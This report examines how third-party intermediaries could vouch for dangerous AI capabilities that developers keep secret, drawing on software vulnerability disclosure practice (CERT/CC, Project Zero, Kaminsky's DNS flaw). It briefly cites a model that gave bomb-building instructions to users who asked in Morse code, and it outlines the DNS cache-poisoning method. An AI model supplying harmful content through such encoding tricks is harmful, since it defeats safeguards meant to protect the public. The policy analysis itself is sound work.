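# Trusted intermediaries for confirming dangerous AI capabilities that developers withhold

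## What has to be confirmed when a developer withholds a dangerous capability?

On December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). They withheld the details. Such a warning is a *withheld capability claim*, which is a developer's statement that a model can do something dangerous, made without publishing the evidence others would need to check it.

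A hospital that reads the warning can safely conclude very little. It buys its encryption inside other companies' products, doesn't know which mathematical problem the warning concerns, and couldn't rewrite the software even if it knew. It can do little more than ask its suppliers what encryption they use and install their updates promptly, which is good practice even without a warning.

A bank is somewhat better placed, since its staff can list where its systems use each encryption method and rehearse replacing one. But replacement is expensive, and "weaknesses" could mean anything from a shortcut that slightly reduces the work in a still-infeasible computation to a program that can read customers' messages within hours. The bank can therefore justify making the list, but probably not replacing the encryption. A regulator can conclude that it should ask to see the evidence, but not yet that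 the banks it supervises are exposed or that AI developers need a new rule.

The hospital, the bank and the regulator are all *relying parties*, people or institutions that must act on a claim without seeing the evidence. An *intermediary* is a third party that sees what the developer withheld and tells others what it confirms, in a statement called an *attestation*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly describes verification as attesting to claims about an AI system without compromising the system's security or its owner's proprietary information. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests neutral auditors for a similar role. Both works mostly discuss assurances of good behavior, for instance that a developer ran the safety tests it promised. When a developer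 withholds a capability, it is instead claiming that the capability is dangerous, and that changes what the intermediary has to look for.

### Existence, reliability, cost and harm

A developer that says "our model can break this" may mean that the capability exists, that it works reliably, that someone could use it at a certain cost, or that using it would cause real-world harm. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

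The capability's existence is the easiest thing to confirm, because one good demonstration is enough. If an intermediary picks a secret key and watches the model recover it, the model can recover at least that kind of key. A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave out bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

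The intermediary also has to confirm exactly which capability exists. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant scores about 61% on a test of virology knowledge, against 21.6% for human experts. This is good evidence that the variant can answer hard virology questions. But the score excludes questions the model refused, and SecureBio notes that it does not measure how much help an ordinary user would get with the safeguards on.

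Reliability takes many runs to measure. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. That paper is about how often models refuse biology questions, but a single demonstration of any skill likewise can't establish a success rate. The rate matters more when wrong answers are harder for the user to spot. Someone looking for a decryption key can test each candidate and discard the failures, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may be dangerous enough. With advice on growing cells, the user may not discover a mistake until weeks later.

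The resources needed to use a dangerous capability include computing, skilled labor, equipment, time and, for a released model, the effort of getting past its safeguards. A developer with a warehouse of chips and its best researchers may get a result that no criminal has the resources to repeat this year, but that could change by next year. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an August 2026 open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible. The warning is about how much hacking will cost and how soon, so proof that some model can hack would not confirm it.

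The signatories also expected a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), but argued that defenders who moved quickly could use the same advances to fix old weaknesses. Nobody can tell from examining a model whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage, because that depends on who attacks and what the defenders have repaired by then.

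Biology has the best measurements of the gap between capability and harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio. A relying party who saw only this result would reasonably expect AI to help beginners do dangerous work in the laboratory too.

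*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab and a set of tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly half could use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off; the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

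That is a fair reading, but nine successes in total are weak evidence. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

The result is also dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one of the tasks, which required participants to choose DNA fragments and join them. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had asked for the right fragments. But the notebooks showed that many had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, so what looked like a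 lack of hands-on skill was partly due to the models' mistakes. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The reanalysis doesn't show how beginners would do with the newer models, but an attestation about harm clearly needs to include a date and the name of the model.

A capability can also be real without having harmed anyone yet. According to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found theoretical vulnerabilities in two cryptographic algorithms without endangering any system in use.

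### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

A developer can gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is. Fortune (2026) called fear "pretty effective marketing", though it allowed that the fear might be justified in the case of Mythos. An investor may pay more for a company that owns a model too powerful to sell. A developer that already restricts access to its models would also lose less than its competitors under a law that required everyone to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing and suggested that the hype helped to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's chief rival, so his accusation warrants some skepticism too.

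A developer can also gain by saying less, because frank disclosure invites restrictions and bad press. After Anthropic described troubling behavior in its Claude Opus 4 model, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid the same backlash. It noted that OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, saying that the model was not a frontier one. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release some of their unreleased models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies, and those with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

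A relying party cannot simply correct for the developer's bias, because an outsider does not know which way it runs. The same company may lean one way with investors and the other way with a regulator.

A developer's claim that it is withholding a dangerous model has some credibility, because holding back a product costs money and people tend to believe a statement more when the speaker gives something up to make it. Anthropic told Mills that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". But outsiders can rarely see whether the developer is giving up revenue, because to them a model that is too dangerous to sell looks much like one that is unfinished or too expensive to run.

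Even an honest developer can misjudge its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists groupthink, a limited grasp of risks outside the company and the conflict of interest among the reasons self-assessment falls short. Developers' reasoning about how a capability could lead to harm gets especially little outside checking. OpenAI, for example, consults external experts on its accounts of how a model might cause severe harm but approves those accounts internally, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company a score of 25% for third-party validation.

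The argument goes back at least to GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. Critics called this hype. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model that November, which let outsiders test it themselves.

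### When the proof is the recipe

Publishing everything would settle whether a capability exists, but it would also give others that capability. The best possible proof that an attack works is a working attack program, which anyone who obtained it could use. Much of the surrounding material is also risky to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for fear of misuse, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Even a partial account can help an attacker by revealing which algorithm is worth a few months' work. The hospital also could not understand the proof on its own and would still need someone to interpret it.

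Economists know a version of this problem as the information paradox. Arrow (1962) described it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, a paper on why markets supply too little research. Suppose an inventor offers to sell a cheaper way of making steel. The steelmaker wants to know what the method is worth before paying, but "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the steelmaker has it for nothing. The inventor foresees this and keeps quiet, so the sale may never happen. Patents help because they let the inventor reveal the method and still charge for its use. But a criminal would ignore a patent on a dangerous capability, and the harm from disclosing it would fall on everyone the criminal attacks.

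Arrow observed that a buyer who cannot inspect information may judge it by the average value of such information in the past. Suppose a bank is warned about its encryption method, and replacing the method would cost $10 million and prevent a $50 million loss if the warning is sound. The bank should act whenever the chance that the warning is sound exceeds 10/50, or 20%. Because it cannot tell sound warnings from false ones, it will ignore every warning if one in ten past warnings was sound, and act on every warning if half were.

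In *Arrow’s Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, Leppälä argues that the paradox is less severe when a buyer knows beforehand whether a piece of information would be relevant, as buyers often can. The buyer is then unsure only whether the seller was capable of getting the information and will report it reliably. The bank is in this position. It knows that a break in its own encryption would matter, but not whether the developer has found one. A third party can check that without passing on how the break works.

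An intermediary is meant to escape the paradox by inspecting the evidence under a promise of secrecy and giving the relying party only a conclusion. It has no use for the secret itself. In the case of the bank that has seen one sound warning in ten, if an intermediary confirms 90% of sound warnings and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, it would confirm 90 sound warnings and 45 false ones out of every 1,000. A confirmed warning would then have a two-in-three chance of being sound, and the bank should act. If the intermediary is lazy or too friendly with developers and confirms half of the false warnings, it would confirm 450 false ones alongside the 90 sound ones. The chance would drop to one in six, which is below the bank's threshold, so the attestation would not change the bank's decision.

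So the relying party still has to trust someone else's check, and has to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

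Several candidates for the role already exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of cryptographers who advise on disclosing advances in code-breaking.

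### Terms from cryptography and computer security

Two cryptographic tools might remove some of the need for trust. A *commitment* is a published fingerprint, or hash, of a secret text, which can later prove that the text existed in the same form when the hash was published. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

People in computer security have dealt with dangerous secrets for longer than people in AI have, and they have their own names for those involved. The *finder* discovers a flaw, the *vendor* makes the flawed product, and a *coordinator* is a third party who manages the case between them. They usually aim for *coordinated disclosure*, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and later tell the public, on an agreed date. During the *embargo*, the agreed period before that date, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret.

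An embargo can fail even if nobody breaks it, through *rediscovery*, when someone else independently finds the withheld flaw or method. *Free-riding* means benefiting from shared warnings or checks without sharing the work or the cost. *Capture* occurs when an intermediary comes to serve its funders, sources or government sponsors instead of the relying parties.

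## How do coordinators and embargoes handle a secret software flaw?

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Two people at DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities that were trying to stop it. One of them wrote to the head of the agency to recommend a permanent team. In December DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, with a coordination center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

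DARPA reasoned that the network contained too many kinds of machine for any one organization to keep experts on all of them, so somebody had to know which experts to call. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's own magazine, explained that in an emergency the affected sites often had more trouble communicating with each other than with the technical problem. DARPA also made the team a focal point for identifying and repairing security flaws, so people began sending it secret information about them.

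### The argument over full disclosure

In its early years CERT/CC passed reports of flaws to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Many system administrators thought this let vendors take as long as they liked. Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, gave them an alternative. Anyone could post the full details of a flaw there, and posts often included code that exploited it.

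Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, so secrecy mostly kept the victims ignorant. An administrator who knew the details could switch off the faulty program while waiting for a fix, and a publicly embarrassed vendor would write the fix sooner. Full disclosure also makes a trusted intermediary unnecessary, because any expert who doubts a claim can test it.

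In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, the security engineer Marcus Ranum objected that "full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's programs. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, said in the same article that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one over ten years. The two men were partly worried about different attackers. Publishing a flaw on a mailing list gives unskilled attackers a working tool but does little for a skilled intruder who already has the flaw.

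*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted on Bugtraq, announced that from October 9, 2000, CERT/CC would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. As a compromise, CERT/CC stopped insisting that a fix come before publication, and finders who accepted the policy gave up publishing immediately. They usually gave up publishing exploit code too, since CERT/CC notes that coordinated disclosures typically omit it to slow attackers down.

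Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that the delay would help "the bad guys", who "don't need 45 days". He also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells those who want a shorter wait that 45 days is already tough for a large organization, and that a tighter deadline wouldn't realistically help. It tells those who would rather keep unfixed flaws quiet that finders who see no responsible way to publish often publish anyway, to force the vendor to act.

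Google chose a longer deadline in 2014, when it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ last updated in July 2025, reported that many fixes had taken more than six months and that some flaws had never been repaired. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days.

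After Project Zero exposed flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it agreed to wait up to 14 more days before publishing if a vendor had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). By January 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws in time, and Project Zero began to wait the full 90 days even when a fix came early (Willis, 2020). It later replaced this rule with a 30-day gap between the fix and the publication of technical details, so that people had time to install the update (Willis, 2021).

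In July 2025 Project Zero announced that it would start publishing the vendor's name, the product and the relevant dates within about a week of reporting a flaw, sooner than before (Willis, 2025). It would leave out technical details. The aim was to alert companies that build the faulty component into their own products. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. That argument is reasonable for a phone's media player, but less reasonable for a standard encryption algorithm that experts have studied for years without finding a serious weakness, because even a hint can direct an attacker's search.

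### One case, from report to publication

Suppose someone finds that a home router gives control to anyone who sends it a certain malformed message. The finder could write directly to the router's maker. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* offers help when that isn't enough, for example because the maker can't be reached or denies that the flaw exists, or because other companies' products may have the same flaw.

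The finder reports the flaw through an online form. CERT/CC replies with a case number and, as its *Case Handling* describes, marks the report as pending while staff ask any questions they have. At this point only the finder and CERT/CC know about the flaw, unless the finder has told someone else or another person has discovered it independently. CERT/CC regards the finder as the owner of the information and controls only what it publishes itself, so the finder can make the flaw public at any time.

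CERT/CC then analyzes the report, tries to verify it, and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or CERT/CC lacks the staff, so a refusal doesn't mean the finder was wrong. At this point, CERT/CC hasn't told anyone else about the flaw. A rejected finder can still approach the vendor alone or publish.

If CERT/CC accepts the report, it sends it to the router's vendor, with the finder's name unless the finder objects. The vendor then has what it needs to reproduce the flaw. It can also end the secrecy by publishing a warning or releasing a patch. A patch can reveal the flaw because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what changed.

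The faulty code may come from a supplier that sells it to a dozen router makers, in which case CERT/CC helps notify the router makers too. Since 2020 it has run such cases on an online platform called VINCE, where everyone in a case sees the whole discussion. People who join late can also read the earlier posts, according to CERT/CC. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsored VINCE, opened a replacement called VINCE-NT on September 17, 2026. CISA hosts and manages the new platform itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Finders who report to CISA must now use it (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

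The embargo normally lasts 45 days, starting from the initial report under CERT/CC's formal policy, but from the first attempt to contact the vendor under its step-by-step guide. During this time, CERT/CC may also tell outside experts, its sponsors, vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

A vendor can ask for a longer embargo but cannot insist on one. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor. It suggests granting more time to a vendor that has cooperated and has a reasonable explanation, but says that nobody has to wait indefinitely for one that is making no progress. If attackers start using the flaw, or someone else publishes it, all parties should drop the embargo and issue whatever advice they have. If a second finder reports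 the same flaw privately, the vendor should consider moving faster, because the flaw is evidently not that hard to find.

One or two weeks before the publication date, CERT/CC sends a draft of its public warning to the finder and the vendor for comment. CERT/CC or the vendor assigns the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws. They publish on the agreed day, ideally with a patch. If the vendor has ignored every message, CERT/CC can publish without the vendor's involvement, according to its *For Reporters*. Anyone who owns the router can then test the claim.

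### What the coordinator checks

CERT/CC examines each report and tries to confirm that it is correct, but it doesn't promise to reproduce every flaw in a laboratory. If the finder and the vendor disagree about whether the flaw exists or how serious it is, CERT/CC "may be able to provide independent testing and analysis". For the router, that could mean buying one and sending it the malformed message.

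The vendor does most of the remaining work because it has the source code and knows which models share it. It can determine which products are affected, and write a patch that doesn't break something else, much more easily than CERT/CC can. CERT/CC may help to test the patch. Because the vendor has a reason to play the flaw down, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement alongside its own warning, even when the two conflict, so readers can at least see that there is a dispute.

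A fairly light check is good enough here because people have to rely on it for only about 45 days. If CERT/CC makes a mistake, outsiders can discover it soon after publication, and a coordinator that made many mistakes would lose its reputation. An intermediary that vouched for a permanently secret AI capability would have no publication date after which outsiders could catch its errors, so it would need to check much more thoroughly to deserve the same trust.

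### Why vendors take a deadline seriously

A deadline is a threat to publish the flaw, and it works because the finder can publish without anyone's help. Suppose rushing out a fix would cost a vendor $200,000, while publication of the unfixed flaw would cost it $1 million in lost customers and emergency work. The vendor should rush if it thinks the chance of publication on the deadline is above 20%. If the finder grants every request for more time, that chance falls toward zero and the vendor can safely delay the fix.

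Project Zero makes few exceptions to its disclosure deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five in 12 years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Project Zero also applies the deadline to its employer, Google. Of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, 60 were in Google's products, according to Schoen (2022).

Vendors mostly meet the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws for which a 14-day extension was possible. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch. These figures exclude flaws that the vendor refused to fix, of which Schoen found 14 among the 376. Project Zero publishes such flaws as ordinary bugs, which gives vendors a reason to think carefully before refusing.

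The numbers alone don't prove that the deadline made vendors faster, since they might have sped up anyway. Project Zero's comparison with its earlier experience is better evidence, as is its observation that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. But Project Zero was evaluating its own policy in both cases, and it did not name the vendor. A deadline can also cause problems that such figures don't measure. Microsoft argued that faster is not always better, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, and some vendors have put Project Zero's reports ahead of flaws reported without a deadline.

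A finder who has signed away the right to publish can no longer threaten to do so. Some companies pay for reports only if the finder agrees to stay silent, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal consequences of a non-disclosure agreement before they report. The security company VulnCheck avoids the problem by refusing to take part in programs that prohibit publication. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days, with no extensions.

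An AI developer that withholds a dangerous capability faces much less pressure than the router's maker. The developer has usually discovered the capability itself, and if it shows the evidence only to an intermediary that has promised permanent secrecy, no outsider can threaten to publish it. The intermediary can refuse to issue an attestation, but it can't pressure the developer with a publication deadline.

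### How a broker buys a flaw it has not seen

Unlike CERT/CC, brokers pay finders, so they face Arrow's information paradox, in which a finder who reveals a flaw before being paid has nothing left to sell. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has a practical answer to this problem. TippingPoint, a network security company, started ZDI in 2005, and ZDI later belonged to HP and then to Trend Micro.

The finder sends ZDI the details in confidence. ZDI's researchers reproduce the flaw on their own equipment to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is, then make an offer. If the finder accepts, ZDI pays, reports the flaw to the vendor and keeps the details secret until there is a patch or the vendor's deadline passes. Meanwhile, ZDI's parent company can update its security products to block attacks on the flaw. This protects its customers before the patch arrives and gives the company a reason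 to fund the purchases.

The finder has to trust ZDI not to reject the report and then use it without paying. This is reasonable mainly because ZDI wants to keep buying. For example, a broker might earn a $1,000 profit on each of 500 flaws a year and be able to save $10,000 by stealing one. If word of the theft drove away a tenth of its suppliers for a year, it would lose $50,000. A broker that expected to buy only one flaw would not have this reason to be honest.

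ZDI also sets deadlines. While HP owned it, it cut the time it gave vendors from 180 days to 120, after nine years of its records showed that vendors had responded to deadlines by producing patches faster. Other brokers verify flaws in a similar way but sell them to governments that want to use them, and never tell the vendor. Reproducing a flaw in secret lets the buyer confirm that it is real, but whether the public benefits depends on what the buyer does with it.

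ZDI's method also depends on flaws being easy to reproduce. The finder can send a few pages of text and some code, and a competent researcher with the right router can see whether the attack works. A withheld AI capability is harder to reproduce because the intermediary would need access to the model and perhaps a lot of computing power, both of which the developer controls.

### More reports and less time

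AI has made flaws much easier to find. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), flaw reports across GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, quadrupled in January to March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people submitting them more than doubled. Reports can be wrong, so the number of real flaws found may not have quadrupled, but confirmed flaws have also increased. VulnCheck's *AI assisted vulnerability discovery* found that the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many widely used open-source programs, was publishing over 170% more CVEs. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

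Someone still has to check vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a first wave of AI-written reports that were mostly made up. One reported a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. Curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. The reports then came back in large numbers, and this time most were technically sound.

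Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Writing the fix is usually quicker. AI tools often find a genuine bug but misjudge whether an attacker could exploit it, and several people running the same tool will report the same bug. CERT/CC was already turning away valid reports for lack of time before the number of reports increased, so a coordinator that wants to check every claim will probably have to hire more people, automate part of the checking or decline more cases. The US government has proposed an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to help coordinate the response. Experts thought its promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

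AI has also made secrecy less useful. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim arranged a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag with Linux distributors, who share such warnings on the private mailing list linux-distros. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Paller's complaint that attackers don't need 45 days is much more persuasive now than it was in 2000.

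Project Zero changed its rules in response on November 13, 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) gave two main reasons for speed: attackers are more likely to discover a flaw during the embargo, and they can now use AI to turn a patch into an attack almost immediately. The extra 30 days after a fix had therefore begun to give users a false sense of secrecy. The new policy has a single deadline, with very few exceptions, which will shorten in two steps. The table shows when the technical details become public if the vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, or on day 100 with an extension where the rules allow one.

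| Project Zero's rule | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 trial | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| 2021 ("90 + 30") | Day 77 | Day 120 |
| From November 13, 2026 ("Full 90") | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From February 2, 2027 ("Full 60") | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| From January 3, 2028 ("Full 30") | Day 30 | Day 30 |

When a vendor fixes flaws promptly, the first change gives its users slightly longer before the details come out. The later changes are much harsher. Under the 30-day rule, a vendor that needs 47 days will leave its users exposed to a published flaw for 17 days. Project Zero used to argue that publishing before a fix did little harm, because a typical report covered only one part of an attack and building a usable attack from it took considerable skill. That argument is weaker now that AI can supply some of that skill. Silvanovich accepts that cutting the deadline at once could have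 harmed users, which is why the reduction is gradual.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted also worried that they might have to fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones from other finders, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), from the software company Red Hat, argues more broadly that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Project Zero is betting that vendors can learn to move faster. In 2028 it will give them 30 days, less than the 45 that CERT/CC already considers tough for a large organization.

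## Have outsiders vouched before for flaws whose details stayed secret?

In a few well-known cases, the finder of a serious flaw announced it, withheld the details, and relied on outsiders who had seen them to convince everyone else. The closest precedents are flaws in the internet's address system (2008), St. Jude Medical's heart implants (2016) and AMD's processors (2018). Most flaws that go through a coordinator, by contrast, become public along with their technical details, so nobody has to take the coordinator's word for long.

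### The DNS flaw of 2008

Dan Kaminsky, who led penetration testing at the security company IOActive, came across a flaw in the domain name system (DNS) while looking for a better way to stream video, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). DNS turns a website's name into the numeric address of the server that hosts it.

When a DNS server looks up an address, it sends a question labeled with a number between 0 and 65,535 and accepts a reply with the same number. An attacker can send a burst of forged replies and hope that one matches. Experts had known this for years, but it seemed hard to exploit because the server stores the genuine answer once it arrives and sends no more questions. Kaminsky found that an attacker could keep trying by requesting a series of addresses that don't exist, such as 1.bank.com and 2.bank.com, because the server has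 to send a new question for each one. A forged reply that gets through can also give a false address for the computer that answers questions about all of bank.com, so the attacker gains control of the whole name.

Suppose the attacker can deliver 100 forged replies, each with a different number, before the genuine one arrives. Each attempt then has a 1 in 655 chance of success, and a computer can make thousands of attempts. The patch made the server send each question from a randomly chosen port, which the attacker also has to guess. With about 16,000 possible ports, the chance per attempt drops to roughly 1 in 10.7 million. This made every attack that uses forged replies harder without pointing to Kaminsky's trick. On the day the patch was released, Securosis (2008) reported that it did not immediately reveal the flaw.

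According to CERT's timeline of the case (CERT, 2008), its first contact was on March 19, and DNS experts met at Microsoft on March 31. CERT/CC then surveyed about 150 vendors, without giving details, to find out which had written their own DNS software, and sent the technical explanation afterwards. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and others released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky promised to present the full details at the Black Hat security conference a month later.

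Until then, system administrators had to install the patch on trust, and many security researchers objected. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano thought Kaminsky was probably repackaging the old guessing problem. Financial Cryptography's *DNS rebinding attack/patch* (2008) quotes his reaction to the fix: "we already knew you were vulnerable". In *Paul Vixie Responds To DNS Hole Skeptics*, syncro reports that others disliked the secrecy and the publicity for the conference talk.

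Two experts whom Kaminsky had briefed answered the doubters. Paul Vixie, president of the organization that made the most widely used DNS server software, said that the flaw was different from one reported three years earlier. Information Security News reported that David Dagon, a DNS researcher at Georgia Tech, said the world's DNS vendors were unlikely to have all patched together for no reason. Dagon's argument was useful to people who didn't know either man, because anyone could see that the vendors had acted.

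Kaminsky then explained the flaw by phone to Ptacek and a colleague. Ptacek told his readers to patch and wrote, "Dan Was Right. I Was Wrong." He gave no technical reasons, but his readers knew his earlier view and could infer that he had learned something convincing. Microsoft's *Dan's DNS checker* (2008) summarizes Kaminsky's later view that, ideally, many trusted peers would review a flaw and its fix before the patches came out.

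There is no sign that anyone paid these experts to vouch, but they did learn of an important flaw early in exchange for promising not to discuss it publicly, a condition Ptacek called perfectly acceptable (quoted in CGISecurity, 2008). They were also right. *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted* (Prince, 2008) reports that Kaminsky's August 6 talk showed the flaw's consequences extended well beyond forged DNS records.

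By then the details had leaked. On July 21 Halvar Flake, who ran the reverse-engineering company Zynamics, published a guess at how the attack worked. A post on Matasano's blog soon confirmed that he was right, eWeek reported. According to DNS-OARC's *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, Ptacek had apparently drafted the post for August and someone else published it by mistake. Matasano took it down, but copies had already spread. Ptacek wrote "We dropped the ball here" in an apology reproduced by CircleID.

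Researchers disagreed about whether Matasano had leaked anything. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, argued that Flake already had 95% of the attack and that someone would soon have corrected the one remaining mistake. Parity (2008), in *Re: DNS "leak"*, replied that even Flake didn't know whether the attack would work, and that only Kaminsky and the people he had briefed could confirm that it was Kaminsky's. Parity has the better argument, because confirmation from someone who knows the secret lets an attacker start building without first spending time testing the guess. An outsider who vouches for a secret therefore has to stay silent about all guesses, including wrong ones, since ruling those out also narrows the search.

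The secret had lasted about four months from CERT/CC's first contact, but only 13 days after the patches appeared. Wired's Joshua Davis, quoted in a reader's comment on Boing Boing's *How Dan Kaminsky broke and fixed DNS* (2008), contrasted the DNS experts who kept quiet for months with the security researchers who couldn't manage 12 days. The contrast is a little unfair to the researchers, because the patches showed where to look. According to *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008), the slides of a later talk, the first person to work out the flaw needed only about two days. The delay still gave administrators a head start. Kaminsky had expected them to patch half of all servers within a year, and *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* (Kaminsky, 2009) reports that about 66% were patched well before the year was up.

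### CTS Labs and AMD

On March 13, 2018, CTS Labs, an Israeli security company with six employees, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and supporting chips, less than 24 hours after telling AMD about them. The company's website had video interviews and graphics ready for the press, and the company claimed in its report that the flaws could put lives at risk, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). The company left the technical details out of its report.

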